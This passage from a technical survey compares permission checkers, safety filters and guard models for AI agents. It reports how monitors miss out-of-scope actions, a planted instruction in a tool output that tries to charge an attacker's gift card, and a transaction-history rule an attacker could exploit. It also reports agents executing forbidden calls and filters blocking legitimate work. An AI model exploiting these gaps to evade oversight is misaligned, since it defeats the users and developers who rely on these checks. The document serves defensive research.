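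*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily failed reviews can be mistaken for correct denials. Its benchmark presents the same operation with different evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after the delegation ends. Half of the 160 test cases are allowed and half are forbidden.

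In one test, a small model had to give its decision in a structured format along with its findings. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but 58 were blocked because the program couldn't read the model's answer. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations ran. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still blocked every forbidden operation, and 71 of the permitted ones ran.

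Adding a second reviewer can also make results worse. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues found that doing so prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

Two of the eight checkers that Jing and colleagues compared judged all 160 cases correctly. Some current models can therefore apply permission rules accurately when given the rules and the evidence. This fits the finding that the main thing Yang and colleagues' checkers lacked was the rules.

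Yang and colleagues also tested whether facts about the target would help. They gave nine models, in ten configurations, the same 227 actions with different amounts of information.

| Information given to the checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The above, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The above, plus the target's current details, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

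Telling a checker that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker is also given the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. The rules alone may not be enough either, because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. The miss rate for job cancellations was 60% when the checker was given the rules without tool outputs, and 4% when it was given both.

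Claude Code and Qwen Code both withhold tool outputs from their checkers. Yang and colleagues didn't test how hostile text in those outputs would affect a checker that could read it. A developer could instead give the checker only selected facts, as Claude Code now does with unsaved changes.

### Errors that remain

When the rules were stated, the three products still approved 26 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, counting only the first of Codex's two runs. Yang and colleagues sorted these misses by cause.

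| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The facts needed were only in tool outputs | 6 |
| The checker approved the action because the risk was low or the action was reversible | 7 |
| The command didn't actually change anything | 3 |
| Unknown, because the checker's explanation wasn't saved | 10 |

The approvals based on low risk come mostly from Codex, whose checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In its second run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated as high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk. To fix this error, the product would need a rule that blocks any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk. Better information wouldn't help, because the checker had already rated authorisation as low in those 16 cases.

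The results for stated rules are probably close to the best these checkers can do, because Yang and colleagues took complete, correct rules from the benchmark's answer key. Real users are unlikely to write rules that good. The researchers didn't test partial or mistaken rules, or measure how often an agent would have to interrupt people to get the rules. All of their evidence on misses comes from one benchmark that is ambiguous by design, and every out-of-scope action arose from a harmless request. The original miss rates of 54% to 93% therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for everyday work, where many requests name their target.

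### Measuring what a defence would allow

Tests like these cover only the actions that agents happened to propose. Sharma and colleagues designed Ajar to test other actions as well. It generates 3,551 different tool calls for the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and checks whether each defence would allow them. Most of the calls are unnecessary for the task. Some use an unrelated tool, some use the right tool on the wrong object, and others are those an attacker's planted text is meant to produce.

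Ajar gives each unnecessary call a weight *w* according to the harm it could do.

| Type of call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible and limited to the user's own data, such as reading a file | 1 |
| Reversible but affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible but affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible and affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

The defence's *leakage* is the harm-weighted share of unnecessary calls that it allows:

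leakage = (sum of *w* over the unnecessary calls allowed) / (sum of *w* over all unnecessary calls)

Suppose the unnecessary calls are two file reads, with a weight of 1 each, and a payment to a stranger, with a weight of 27. The total weight is 29, so a defence that allows the reads but blocks the payment has a leakage of 2/29, or about 0.07, compared with 27/29, or about 0.93, for one that does the reverse. A defence that blocks every call has no leakage, so Ajar also measures the share of needed calls that each defence allows.

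The table compares two reference lists with five real defences, all using Claude Sonnet 5 as the model that writes the policy or judges the calls. The last column comes from separate runs of the tasks with and without each defence.

| Defence | Basis of the decision | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-name allowlist | Names of the tools the task needs | 0.355 | 100% | Not tested |
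| Argument-exact list | Tools and arguments from the benchmark's answers | 0.002 | 91% | Not tested |
| Progent | Model-written policy | 0.103 | 90% | 0.0 |
| AC4A | Model-written policy | 0.111 | 72% | −35.1 |
| CaMeL | Model-written program, with checks on where data came from | 0.090 | 70% | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | Model's judgement of each call | 0.081 | 96% | −11.3 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Model's judgement of each call | 0.301 | Not measured | −3.4 |

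The argument-exact list shows that a written constraint can be very strict and still allow most of the needed calls, but whoever writes it has to know the correct calls in advance. When a model writes the constraint from the user's request, leakage is between 0.09 and 0.13 with either Sonnet 5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. That is about a third of the leakage of a list of tool names, though AC4A and CaMeL also refuse more than a quarter of the needed calls.

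Permission Assistant, a learned checker, leaks about as much as the model-written policies. The confidence intervals of these four defences overlap, so the test doesn't establish which leaks least, but it does show that judging each call with a model doesn't have to leak more than writing a policy first. Permission Assistant allowed 96% of needed calls but still lowered the agent's task completion rate by 11.3 percentage points, probably because one refusal can end a task that takes several steps.

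Auto mode's leakage of 0.301 is clearly higher than the other four's, but the figure isn't strictly comparable because Sharma and colleagues had to test auto mode inside Claude Code. They instructed the agent to propose each call and recorded the checker's verdict. The agent declined to propose roughly one call in nine, so auto mode's score excludes those calls. If the agent mostly declined the harmful ones, auto mode was judged on an unrepresentative sample. The checker also saw each call without the earlier steps of the task that it would normally use as context.

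When the researchers put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as consent. They therefore put the instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input that a developer normally writes.

Ajar also counts any unnecessary call as leakage, even a harmless look at an account balance, but auto mode's developers built it to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions. When every call has the same weight, auto mode's leakage rises to 0.54, so it was more likely to block the harmful calls than the harmless ones. Harmless calls don't explain all of the leakage, though, because it was still 0.28 when Sharma and colleagues tripled the weight of the most harmful calls to 81.

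Auto mode refused between 4 and 8 of 316 calls that a task was entitled to make at that point, depending on the run. Permission Assistant refused 17, Progent 42, AC4A 93 and CaMeL 102. Auto mode's looser limits therefore interfere less with legitimate work, which fits the small drop in completed tasks. These counts are the nearest substitute for the share of needed calls that auto mode allows, for which there is no figure.

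In the rent task, auto mode was more accurate than the model-written policies. Auto mode and Permission Assistant both allowed the agent to set the rent to the correct amount, 1,200, and refused 0 and 0.01. Progent and AC4A allowed all three amounts, and CaMeL refused all three.

Ajar's labels are another source of uncertainty. AgentDojo's own checks confirm 27% of them, and the rest depend on the rules that Sharma and colleagues used to generate the calls. If an agent could complete a task differently from the benchmark's answer, Ajar may label a reasonable call as unnecessary.

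## What must be redone when the agent or its setting changes?

An error rate describes a filter in the setting where it was measured, and that setting rarely lasts. Developers give an agent new tools, move a policy to another robot, replace the model that chooses the actions, change what the agent may do, or deploy it in new places. These changes affect different parts of a constraint, so the common claims that written rules don't transfer to new settings and that learned models generalise are each true of some changes and false of others.

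A hand-written constraint has a rule, the state variables the rule refers to (such as the payee or the distance to the car ahead), and parameters (such as a £500 limit). A learned constraint has model weights, a threshold, the calibration data used to set the threshold, and sometimes a prompt. The table shows which of these parts can usually be kept when the agent or its setting changes.

| Change | Written constraint | Learned constraint |
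|---|---|---|
| New tools or robot body | The rule's purpose survives. The state variables need rewriting and the parameters need checking | Weights and prompt may still work for new tools, but probably not for a new body. The threshold needs new calibration data |
| New agent model, same actions | Everything survives, unless the parameters came from the old model's behaviour | Everything may survive if the filter reads only the actions. If it reads the agent's internal activations, it needs a new threshold or new weights |
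| New policy | The rule or its parameters change. The state variables survive if they cover the new policy | Weights survive only if the model takes the policy as an input. The prompt changes and the threshold needs retesting |
| New environment | The rule survives, and so do the state variables if the sensors can still measure them. Parameters may change | Weights and prompt may still work. The threshold needs new calibration data |

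### One rule language for three kinds of agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger event, predicates (true-or-false tests in ordinary code) and an enforcement action. For example, a rule with the trigger `Transfer`, the predicate `!is_to_family_member` (`!` means "not") and the action `user_inspection` makes the agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. Other enforcement actions stop the agent, run a prepared action, or make the language model reconsider.

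The researchers used this language for an agent that runs Python code, a simulated household robot, and Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

| | Code | Household robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example trigger | `PythonREPL` (the agent is about to run code) | `pour` | `state_change` |
| Example predicate | `request_untrusted_source` | `!is_into_wettable_object` | `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)` |
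| Example enforcement | Ask the user | Stop | Set the gaps for following, yielding and overtaking |
| Hand-written rules | 25 for 750 risky cases | 12 for 250 risky cases | 6 for 8 scenarios |
| Result | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | No hazardous task completed; safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | No violation in any scenario |

The form of the rules and the general enforcement actions carried over between domains, but the events, predicates and numbers did not. For example, code that detects an untrusted web address can't detect whether a laptop might get wet. The driving rules reused predicates and actions from earlier research, however, so predicates for a new domain don't always have to be written from scratch.

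The paper's figure for code is over 90%, which seems to leave out two categories where the agent ran 58 programs that lacked the flaw the test had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. They had written the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the perfect scores in the other domains show that the language can express such rules, but not that the rules would cover a hazard the benchmarks hadn't described.

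A later test strongly supports the claim that written rules don't transfer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, wrote AgentSpec rules for each of AgentDojo's four tool sets and applied them to the other three. In ten of the twelve combinations, the rules caught nothing. For example, a rule written for Slack's `send_channel_message` doesn't cover the office tool `send_email`, although both send text to somebody.

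This paper, which shares all three of AgentSpec's authors, proposes a learned monitor called DART. It measures how far the agent's internal activations have moved in a direction associated with harmful runs. Unlike the written rules, DART generalised across this change. After training on three of the tool sets, it had a detection score between 0.85 and 0.96 on the fourth.

Developers have less to rewrite if each rule refers to a kind of action, such as "sends data to a person", and a separate list assigns each tool to a kind. A new tool then needs only a new entry in the list. That entry can still be wrong, as when Slack tools counted as approvals because "Slack" contains the letters "ack". Some new tools need no rule because they enforce the policy themselves.

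When the robot arm is replaced, the inequality in a control barrier function stays the same, but someone has to supply the new arm's dimensions and how it responds to commands. LatentSafe learned this kind of information from recordings of one arm, so it would probably need recordings of the new arm.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model can do some of the rewriting. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested this with OpenAI's o1, which was the strongest model available at the time. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 and a system that detects incidents just after they happen.

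| Agent | Risky cases stopped, o1's rules | Incidents detected, GPT-5's rules | Incidents detected, hand-written rules in AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 87.3% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Household robot | 71.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Driving | 5 of 8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Computer use | Not tested | 88.6% | 93.6% |

The o1 and GPT-5 columns aren't directly comparable. Both models are also out of date, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages. AIR is a learned constraint, like Claude Code's auto mode, because the agent's own model applies AIR's plain-English rules.

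Some rules were too narrow. One of o1's rules protected only the configuration files named in its examples, and another limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When o1 was asked to prevent harmful pouring, its rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Of the actions the household rules blocked, 95.6% were blocked correctly, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. People can often spot such problems by reading a rule before it is used, and Xiao and colleagues recommend doing so.

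### A new agent model behind the same actions

Written rules usually transfer well when only the agent's model changes, unless their parameters came from one model's behaviour. A £500 limit applies whichever model proposes the payment, and the proof for the water-tank shield holds however the agent chooses its actions. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues built an allowlist from one model's harmless runs, it blocked between 50% and 90% of harmless Slack runs by two other models, because those models did the same work differently.

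A learned checker that reads only tool calls can keep its weights when the agent changes, although the new agent may propose actions that the old tests never covered. Replacing the checker's own model is riskier, since one stronger model stopped returning any verdicts to Claude Code. Changing the agent is most likely to disrupt filters that read its activations.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how updating a language model affects *probes*, small linear classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. Their probes flagged harmful prompts, not actions, but a probe on actions would face the same problem.

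In 10 of 18 tests, the false-block rate at least doubled, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one test the probe became too lenient instead, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, and the chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The problem was therefore the threshold rather than the weights, and checking only the ranking would have missed it.

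The repair needed no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and used the prompts' scores to reset the threshold. In the nine tests of the first phase, this returned the false-block rate to within about 4% of its target. This method doesn't measure how many harmful prompts get through, which requires labelled harmful prompts.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining such classifiers after every model update, because their performance collapsed when the researchers shifted their inputs by 1% to 2%. That shift was artificial, and results from real updates suggest that resetting the threshold is often enough. But if the new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the old classifier can't run. DART must be fitted to each model separately, and it caught 25% of successful Slack attacks on one model and all of them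 on another.

### A new policy

Changing a written policy may mean editing one number, such as a payment limit. A rule about who owns a file takes more work if the program has no record of ownership. Most learned filters have the policy built into their weights, so a filter that learned to prevent spills can't enforce a rule about fragile objects. Some newer designs avoid this by taking the constraint as an input at run time.

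*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with an image of the failure to avoid, such as objects lying in one corner of a table. A world model compresses the image and the robot's current view. Another network, the *projector*, converts both so that scenes with objects in similar places get a high similarity score. A scene counts as a failure if it is too similar to the user's image. The value function takes that image as a second input and estimates whether the robot can still avoid such a scene. Training uses random images from the recordings in place of the user's, so the filter learns many constraints at once.

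Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold from pairs of images that people have labelled as similar or different. A user can therefore enlarge the forbidden area without retraining the filter. In a simulation, increasing the radius from 0.3 m to 0.5 m raised a car's average closest approach from 0.38 m to 0.57 m. The statistical guarantee covers the similarity score but not the value function's predictions.

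Flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly in that simulation. Averaged over safe and unsafe states, AnySafe was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. Without the projector, AnySafe was right 75.5% of the time. On a real arm that swept small objects across a table, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each for one forbidden region. When they chose a new region between two of these, AnySafe recognised it from an image, but none of the fixed filters did.

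This is good evidence that a learned filter can generalise, but only among similar constraints. AnySafe adapts only to images like those in the world model's training data. The projector in the sweeping task also learned from the positions of objects, so an image of a spill would probably not work.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, describes a filter that takes its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained vision-language-action model combines the sentence, the camera images and the arm's position into one list of numbers. A safety critic uses that list to score each proposed action. If the score is too low, the filter samples other actions and runs the acceptable one closest to the proposal. The table compares this general filter with a separate filter for each constraint, over 50 simulated scenes per task.

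| Task | Measure | No filter | Separate filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | Runs with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| | Runs completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in order | Correct blocks grasped | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| | Runs completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

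One filter can perform roughly as well as several, but neither version is reliable on the collision tasks. A new type of constraint would also require new training, which needs a way to decide what counts as a failure. To do this, the researchers used exact distances from the simulator. They also tried eleven vision-language models as judges, but the most accurate recognised only 56% of failures.

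For tool-using agents, the run-time constraint is usually a written policy in the model's prompt. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to read a policy of up to 100 rules and a record of the agent's actions, then name the rules the agent broke. They compared it with DynaGuard, an earlier guard of this type, on each guard's own benchmark. About half the cases in each benchmark are violations.

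| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's benchmark | Accuracy on DynaGuard's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, with fixed risk categories | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Both specialised guards lost accuracy outside the settings they were built for. The guard with fixed categories caught 26% of violations on the first benchmark and 2% on the second, even though the policy was in its input. *UniGuard* (2026) found a similar limit when it added policies to a small guard's training data. The guard's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a related benchmark but barely improved on two others.

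A guard can also reach a verdict without relying on the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) took cases that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made the behaviour acceptable. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of these cases, compared with 64% for a smaller general model and 82% for that model with reasoning. A developer who relaxes a policy therefore can't assume the guard's verdicts will change to match, whereas deleting a rule from code always removes its effect.

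### A new environment

Written rules can keep working in unfamiliar settings if the facts they rely on still hold. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a rule-based guard to a learned driving policy without retraining it. The guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points in unfamiliar scenarios. In familiar ones, it lowered the benchmark's combined score by 2.5%, because its cautious margins slowed the car when the policy was already driving well. A rule's parameters may still need adjusting, since a following distance worked out for a dry road is too short on a wet one.

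The language-conditioned filter had more trouble with unfamiliar objects. In each scene, the sentence forbade touching one of two objects and didn't mention the other. The researchers steered the arm towards each object in turn, first in scenes with objects from training and then in scenes with new ones.

| Task | Object | Touched, objects from training | Touched, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | Forbidden | 26% | 52% |
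| | Permitted | 74% | 60% |
| Wipe a table | Forbidden | 38% | 56% |
| | Permitted | 56% | 70% |

In the first task, the arm hit new forbidden objects twice as often as familiar ones, and the filter barely distinguished the new ones from permitted objects. When the robot stacked three blocks, new colours made no real difference, and it grasped the correct blocks in 82% of runs. With four blocks, new colours reduced that share from 64% to 44%. The filter generalised to some new scenes but not others, and testing was needed to find out which.

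### The recurring work

The number of rules depends more on how many kinds of risk there are than on how many cases. One AgentSpec rule about pouring covered 96 risky household cases, but Xiao and colleagues found that a new kind of risk usually needs a new rule. Learned filters need fewer rules but more data.

| Constraint | What somebody had to prepare | When the work recurs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 6 to 25 rules per domain, plus predicates | New tools or a new kind of risk |
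| Probe with a reset threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | Each update of the agent's model |
| DART | 60 labelled runs, plus 40 to set the threshold | Each new agent model |
| AnySafe on the real arm | 1,300 recordings, 300 of them labelled, and 4,000 labelled images for calibration | Probably a new arm or workspace |
| AdaGuard | 10,939 training examples | Probably policies unlike those in training |

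These papers don't report the hours or money spent on maintenance, so they don't show whether hand-written masks or learned models take less to maintain. Both need retesting, because even a rule that is easy to edit can still block the wrong actions, as the airline's baggage gate did. The same stored set of actions, labelled harmless or harmful, can be used to test both, but someone has to keep adding actions that the current agent proposes.

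Developers also have to notice when a mask or filter needs updating. An allowlist blocks every new tool until somebody adds it, so users soon complain. A rule that forbids `send_email` fails silently when the agent gains another way to send a message. Similarly, users notice when a learned filter starts blocking 15% of harmless requests, but they complain less than before when it becomes too lenient.

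## Can a decision be checked and explained afterwards?

Suppose the office agent deletes a colleague's only copy of a spreadsheet, and the colleague asks a month later why the filter allowed it. By then the developers may have changed the rules, the model or the threshold, so the current filter may not be the one that allowed the deletion. How well the developers can answer depends on four tests.

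| Test | Written rule | Learned checker |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone reproduce the decision? | Yes, with the same rules and the same facts | Only with the same model, settings and input, and even then the verdict may vary |
| Can someone trace the reason? | Yes, the rule that blocked the call is the reason | The checker can write a reason, but it may not be what caused the verdict |
| Can someone examine the constraint before use? | Yes, people can read it, and programs can prove some of its properties | People can read the prompt, but not how the model will apply it |
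| Can someone measure the error rate? | Yes, with correctly labelled cases | Yes, with correctly labelled cases and repeated runs |

A constraint can pass some tests and do badly on another. Anyone could read and rerun the airline's baggage gate, for example, but 95% of its blocks were wrong.

### A gate with a machine-checked proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a gate for tool calls whose policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The gate allows a call only if

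(some permit applies) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable prohibition holds) ∧ (no part of the check fails with an error)

The last condition causes a refusal when the order status is missing, whereas the airline gates let a call through if a check crashed. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, then asks the customer to confirm before trying again.

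The program that applies these rules could contain a mistake, such as treating "at some earlier point" as "at the previous step". Sankar and colleagues therefore define the meaning of the rules separately, in temporal logic, and prove that the program's decision matches this definition for every possible history of calls. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down individual calls.

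The researchers tested LEANGUARD on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models and 45 rules. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they executed none. The gate is designed to run only the calls it allows, so the experiment is more useful for measuring the gate's drawbacks.

| Tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed, refusal without a reason | Completed, refusal with failed rules and a hint |
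|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

When the agents received reasons, the overall drop of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance. But the average combines small gains in two domains with a loss of 7.9 points in retail, so the gate may still make a shop's agents perform worse.

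How many legitimate tasks an agent can still complete also depends on what the policy permits. LEANGUARD was tested on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that did not let the agent change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

LEANGUARD does very well on the first two audit tests. When Sankar and colleagues reran the recorded τ²-bench calls and facts through the policy, all 7,720 decisions came out the same. Explicit reasons also let a program search for a permitted alternative to a refused call. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by an argument's value, Lean found a changed call and proved that the policy would allow it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents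 never received its suggestions.

### Compiling a policy document into rules

*NOMOS* starts from an organisation's policy document and doesn't use a theorem prover. Its compiler works in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed". It does this five times.
3. A program checks each proposed rule against the definitions of the tools, then repairs or rejects faulty rules. A majority vote over the five attempts removes unstable ones.
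4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

When a rule later blocks a call, the agent receives the rule's identifier and that sentence, so an auditor can trace the refusal to the original document.

The checks in the third step test whether a rule can work. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so every conversation would have been stuck. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

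The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the 53 retail rules because of structural defects. After it merged duplicates and dropped unstable proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

On τ²-bench, the compiled rules reduced the share of executed changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The evaluation counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because the compiled rules could not detect violations in calls they had already allowed. The single-attempt completion rate didn't change significantly in either domain.

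An outside auditor could examine only part of this system. The paper prints every enforced rule, but the company that built NOMOS keeps private the code that evaluates the rules' conditions. For example, a reader can see that a rule depends on whether the user has confirmed, but can't check how the program determines this.

### When the formal rule misstates the policy

A well-formed rule can still differ in meaning from the policy. The table shows three such rules that NOMOS compiled, all of which passed its structural checks.

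| What the policy meant | What the compiled rule did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request | Blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue | Would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs |
| Don't change the flights on a basic economy booking, though a cabin upgrade is allowed | Blocked cabin upgrades as well | Refused legitimate upgrades |
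| Create a calendar event only with the title and participants the user asked for | Allowed an event if the user had asked for any change at all | Let an attacker's event through |

The researchers caught the first error by replaying the rule over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. A rule that would have refused nearly every payment request in runs that ended well is probably wrong. This replay needs no language model or new test cases, but it can only reveal errors that affect calls in the recordings.

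The second error was harder to find because the hand-written rules used for measurement contained the same mistake. They agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules would have made in the recorded runs. The researchers found the error only after a language-model judge disputed some of the refusals and they checked those refusals against the policy. Agreement between two sets of rules is therefore weak evidence if their authors could have misread the same sentence.

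LEANGUARD's proof would not catch such errors either, because it covers how the program applies a rule, not whether the rule is right. A language model drafted LEANGUARD's formal policies, and people corrected them by hand. These formal versions covered only the parts of each policy that a gate on tool calls can enforce. A language-model judge later flagged 88 runs in which the gate had allowed every executed call. Some of these runs involved requirements missing from the formal policy, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.

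### When the facts are false

LEANGUARD requires a confirmation record as evidence that a customer has agreed, rather than relying on the agent's claim. Each record is tied to the exact call and the current state of the database, and can be used only once. The proof establishes that a matching record exists, but not that the customer agreed. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen. In one case it recorded an approval without the payment limit that the customer had set, and the gate correctly applied its rules to this false record.

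NOMOS also ignores the agent's claims and takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. But an attacker may be able to change what a tool returns. For example, one NOMOS banking rule permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker who sent the account a small payment would appear in that history and become a permitted payee. The benchmark's attacks couldn't create transactions, so the experiments didn't test this. A developer could prevent this attack by limiting the rule to people the user has paid before.

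### Logging what a learned checker read

To rerun a learned checker's decision, a developer needs the exact input, the prompt, the sampling settings, the threshold and the model version. *Version pinning* means using a fixed version of a model, such as `gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14`, instead of a general name that the provider can later point to a newer model. Pinning doesn't guarantee the same answer, because a checker's verdict can change on repeated calls, as the Claude Code checker's did. If the provider withdraws the pinned version, an outside auditor can no longer rerun the decision.

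*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case that shows why the log must contain the checker's actual input. The checker was a language model that had to approve each database change by a shop's agent. To save space, the program gave the checker only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the text it received didn't confirm that the order was pending, and the program ended the run.

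The full conversation contained the status, so a log of the conversation alone would have suggested that the checker had missed it. The checker's actual input showed that the program had cut the status off. In another run, the shortened input left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Retail tool results were more than twice as likely as airline ones to exceed the limit, which may help explain why the strictest version of this check tended to worsen retail results. That trend could be due to chance, and Im did not measure how much of it the missing text explained.

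### Why a written rationale may not be the cause

A learned checker can generate an explanation of its verdict when prompted. The explanation is useful for finding mistakes, but it may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. If the model writes the verdict first, the explanation can't have caused it. Even if the explanation comes first, the model may have relied on something it didn't mention.

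A developer can test an explanation by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a checker blocks the deletion of `final_results.csv` and writes that the file looks like finished work. The developer can rename the file `temp_output.csv`, change nothing else and run the checker several times. If the checker still blocks the deletion just as often, the name probably wasn't the reason.

The same test works for rules. DynaGuard-8B usually kept its verdict after researchers deleted the rule that a case had broken. If it had cited that rule as its reason in those cases, the citation would have been misleading.

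Many decisions come with no rationale. For example, Claude Code's fast stage lets most calls run with only a one-word answer. Developers therefore have the least explanation for the calls that ran, which are the ones that can cause harm.

### Measuring errors when the judges disagree

An error rate is accurate only if the runs are labeled correctly. Developers often use a language model as a judge to label finished runs, because paying people to read thousands of transcripts is expensive. But a judge can give highly consistent verdicts and still be a poor measure of success. Im tested GPT-4.1 mini as a judge on 2,160 τ²-bench runs, and it gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark's scoring.

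Two people then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found 11 runs in which the agent made a database change it should have refused, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im compared the judges with a rule check that tests only whether a task called for a database change and whether one occurred.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
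|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker models. It made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter, so that it caught every forbidden change but failed nearly three quarters of the correct runs.

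The rule check's perfect score on the 11 runs with forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a run only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is exactly what the rule check detects. In the broader set of 53 runs where the agent made the wrong decision about a change, for instance by updating the wrong details, the rule check caught 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. The rule check also needs someone to specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

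The sample of 11 forbidden cases is also small. Even an evaluator that catches all 11 could have a true miss rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. With 100 forbidden cases and no misses, the upper limit would be about 3%. A test set therefore needs many forbidden cases to show that a miss rate is low, whether the constraint is hand-written or learned.

In about a quarter of the runs, Im's two annotators disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy, even after discussing the criteria. None of the study's four main evaluators (the GPT-4.1 mini judge with the policy, the same judge without it, the rule check and the benchmark's scoring) matched the final human labels on this question better than always answering "compliant" would have.

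To see what such disagreements consist of, the NOMOS researchers examined 77 cases in which their hand-written rules and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The policy could be read in more than one way | 43 |
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

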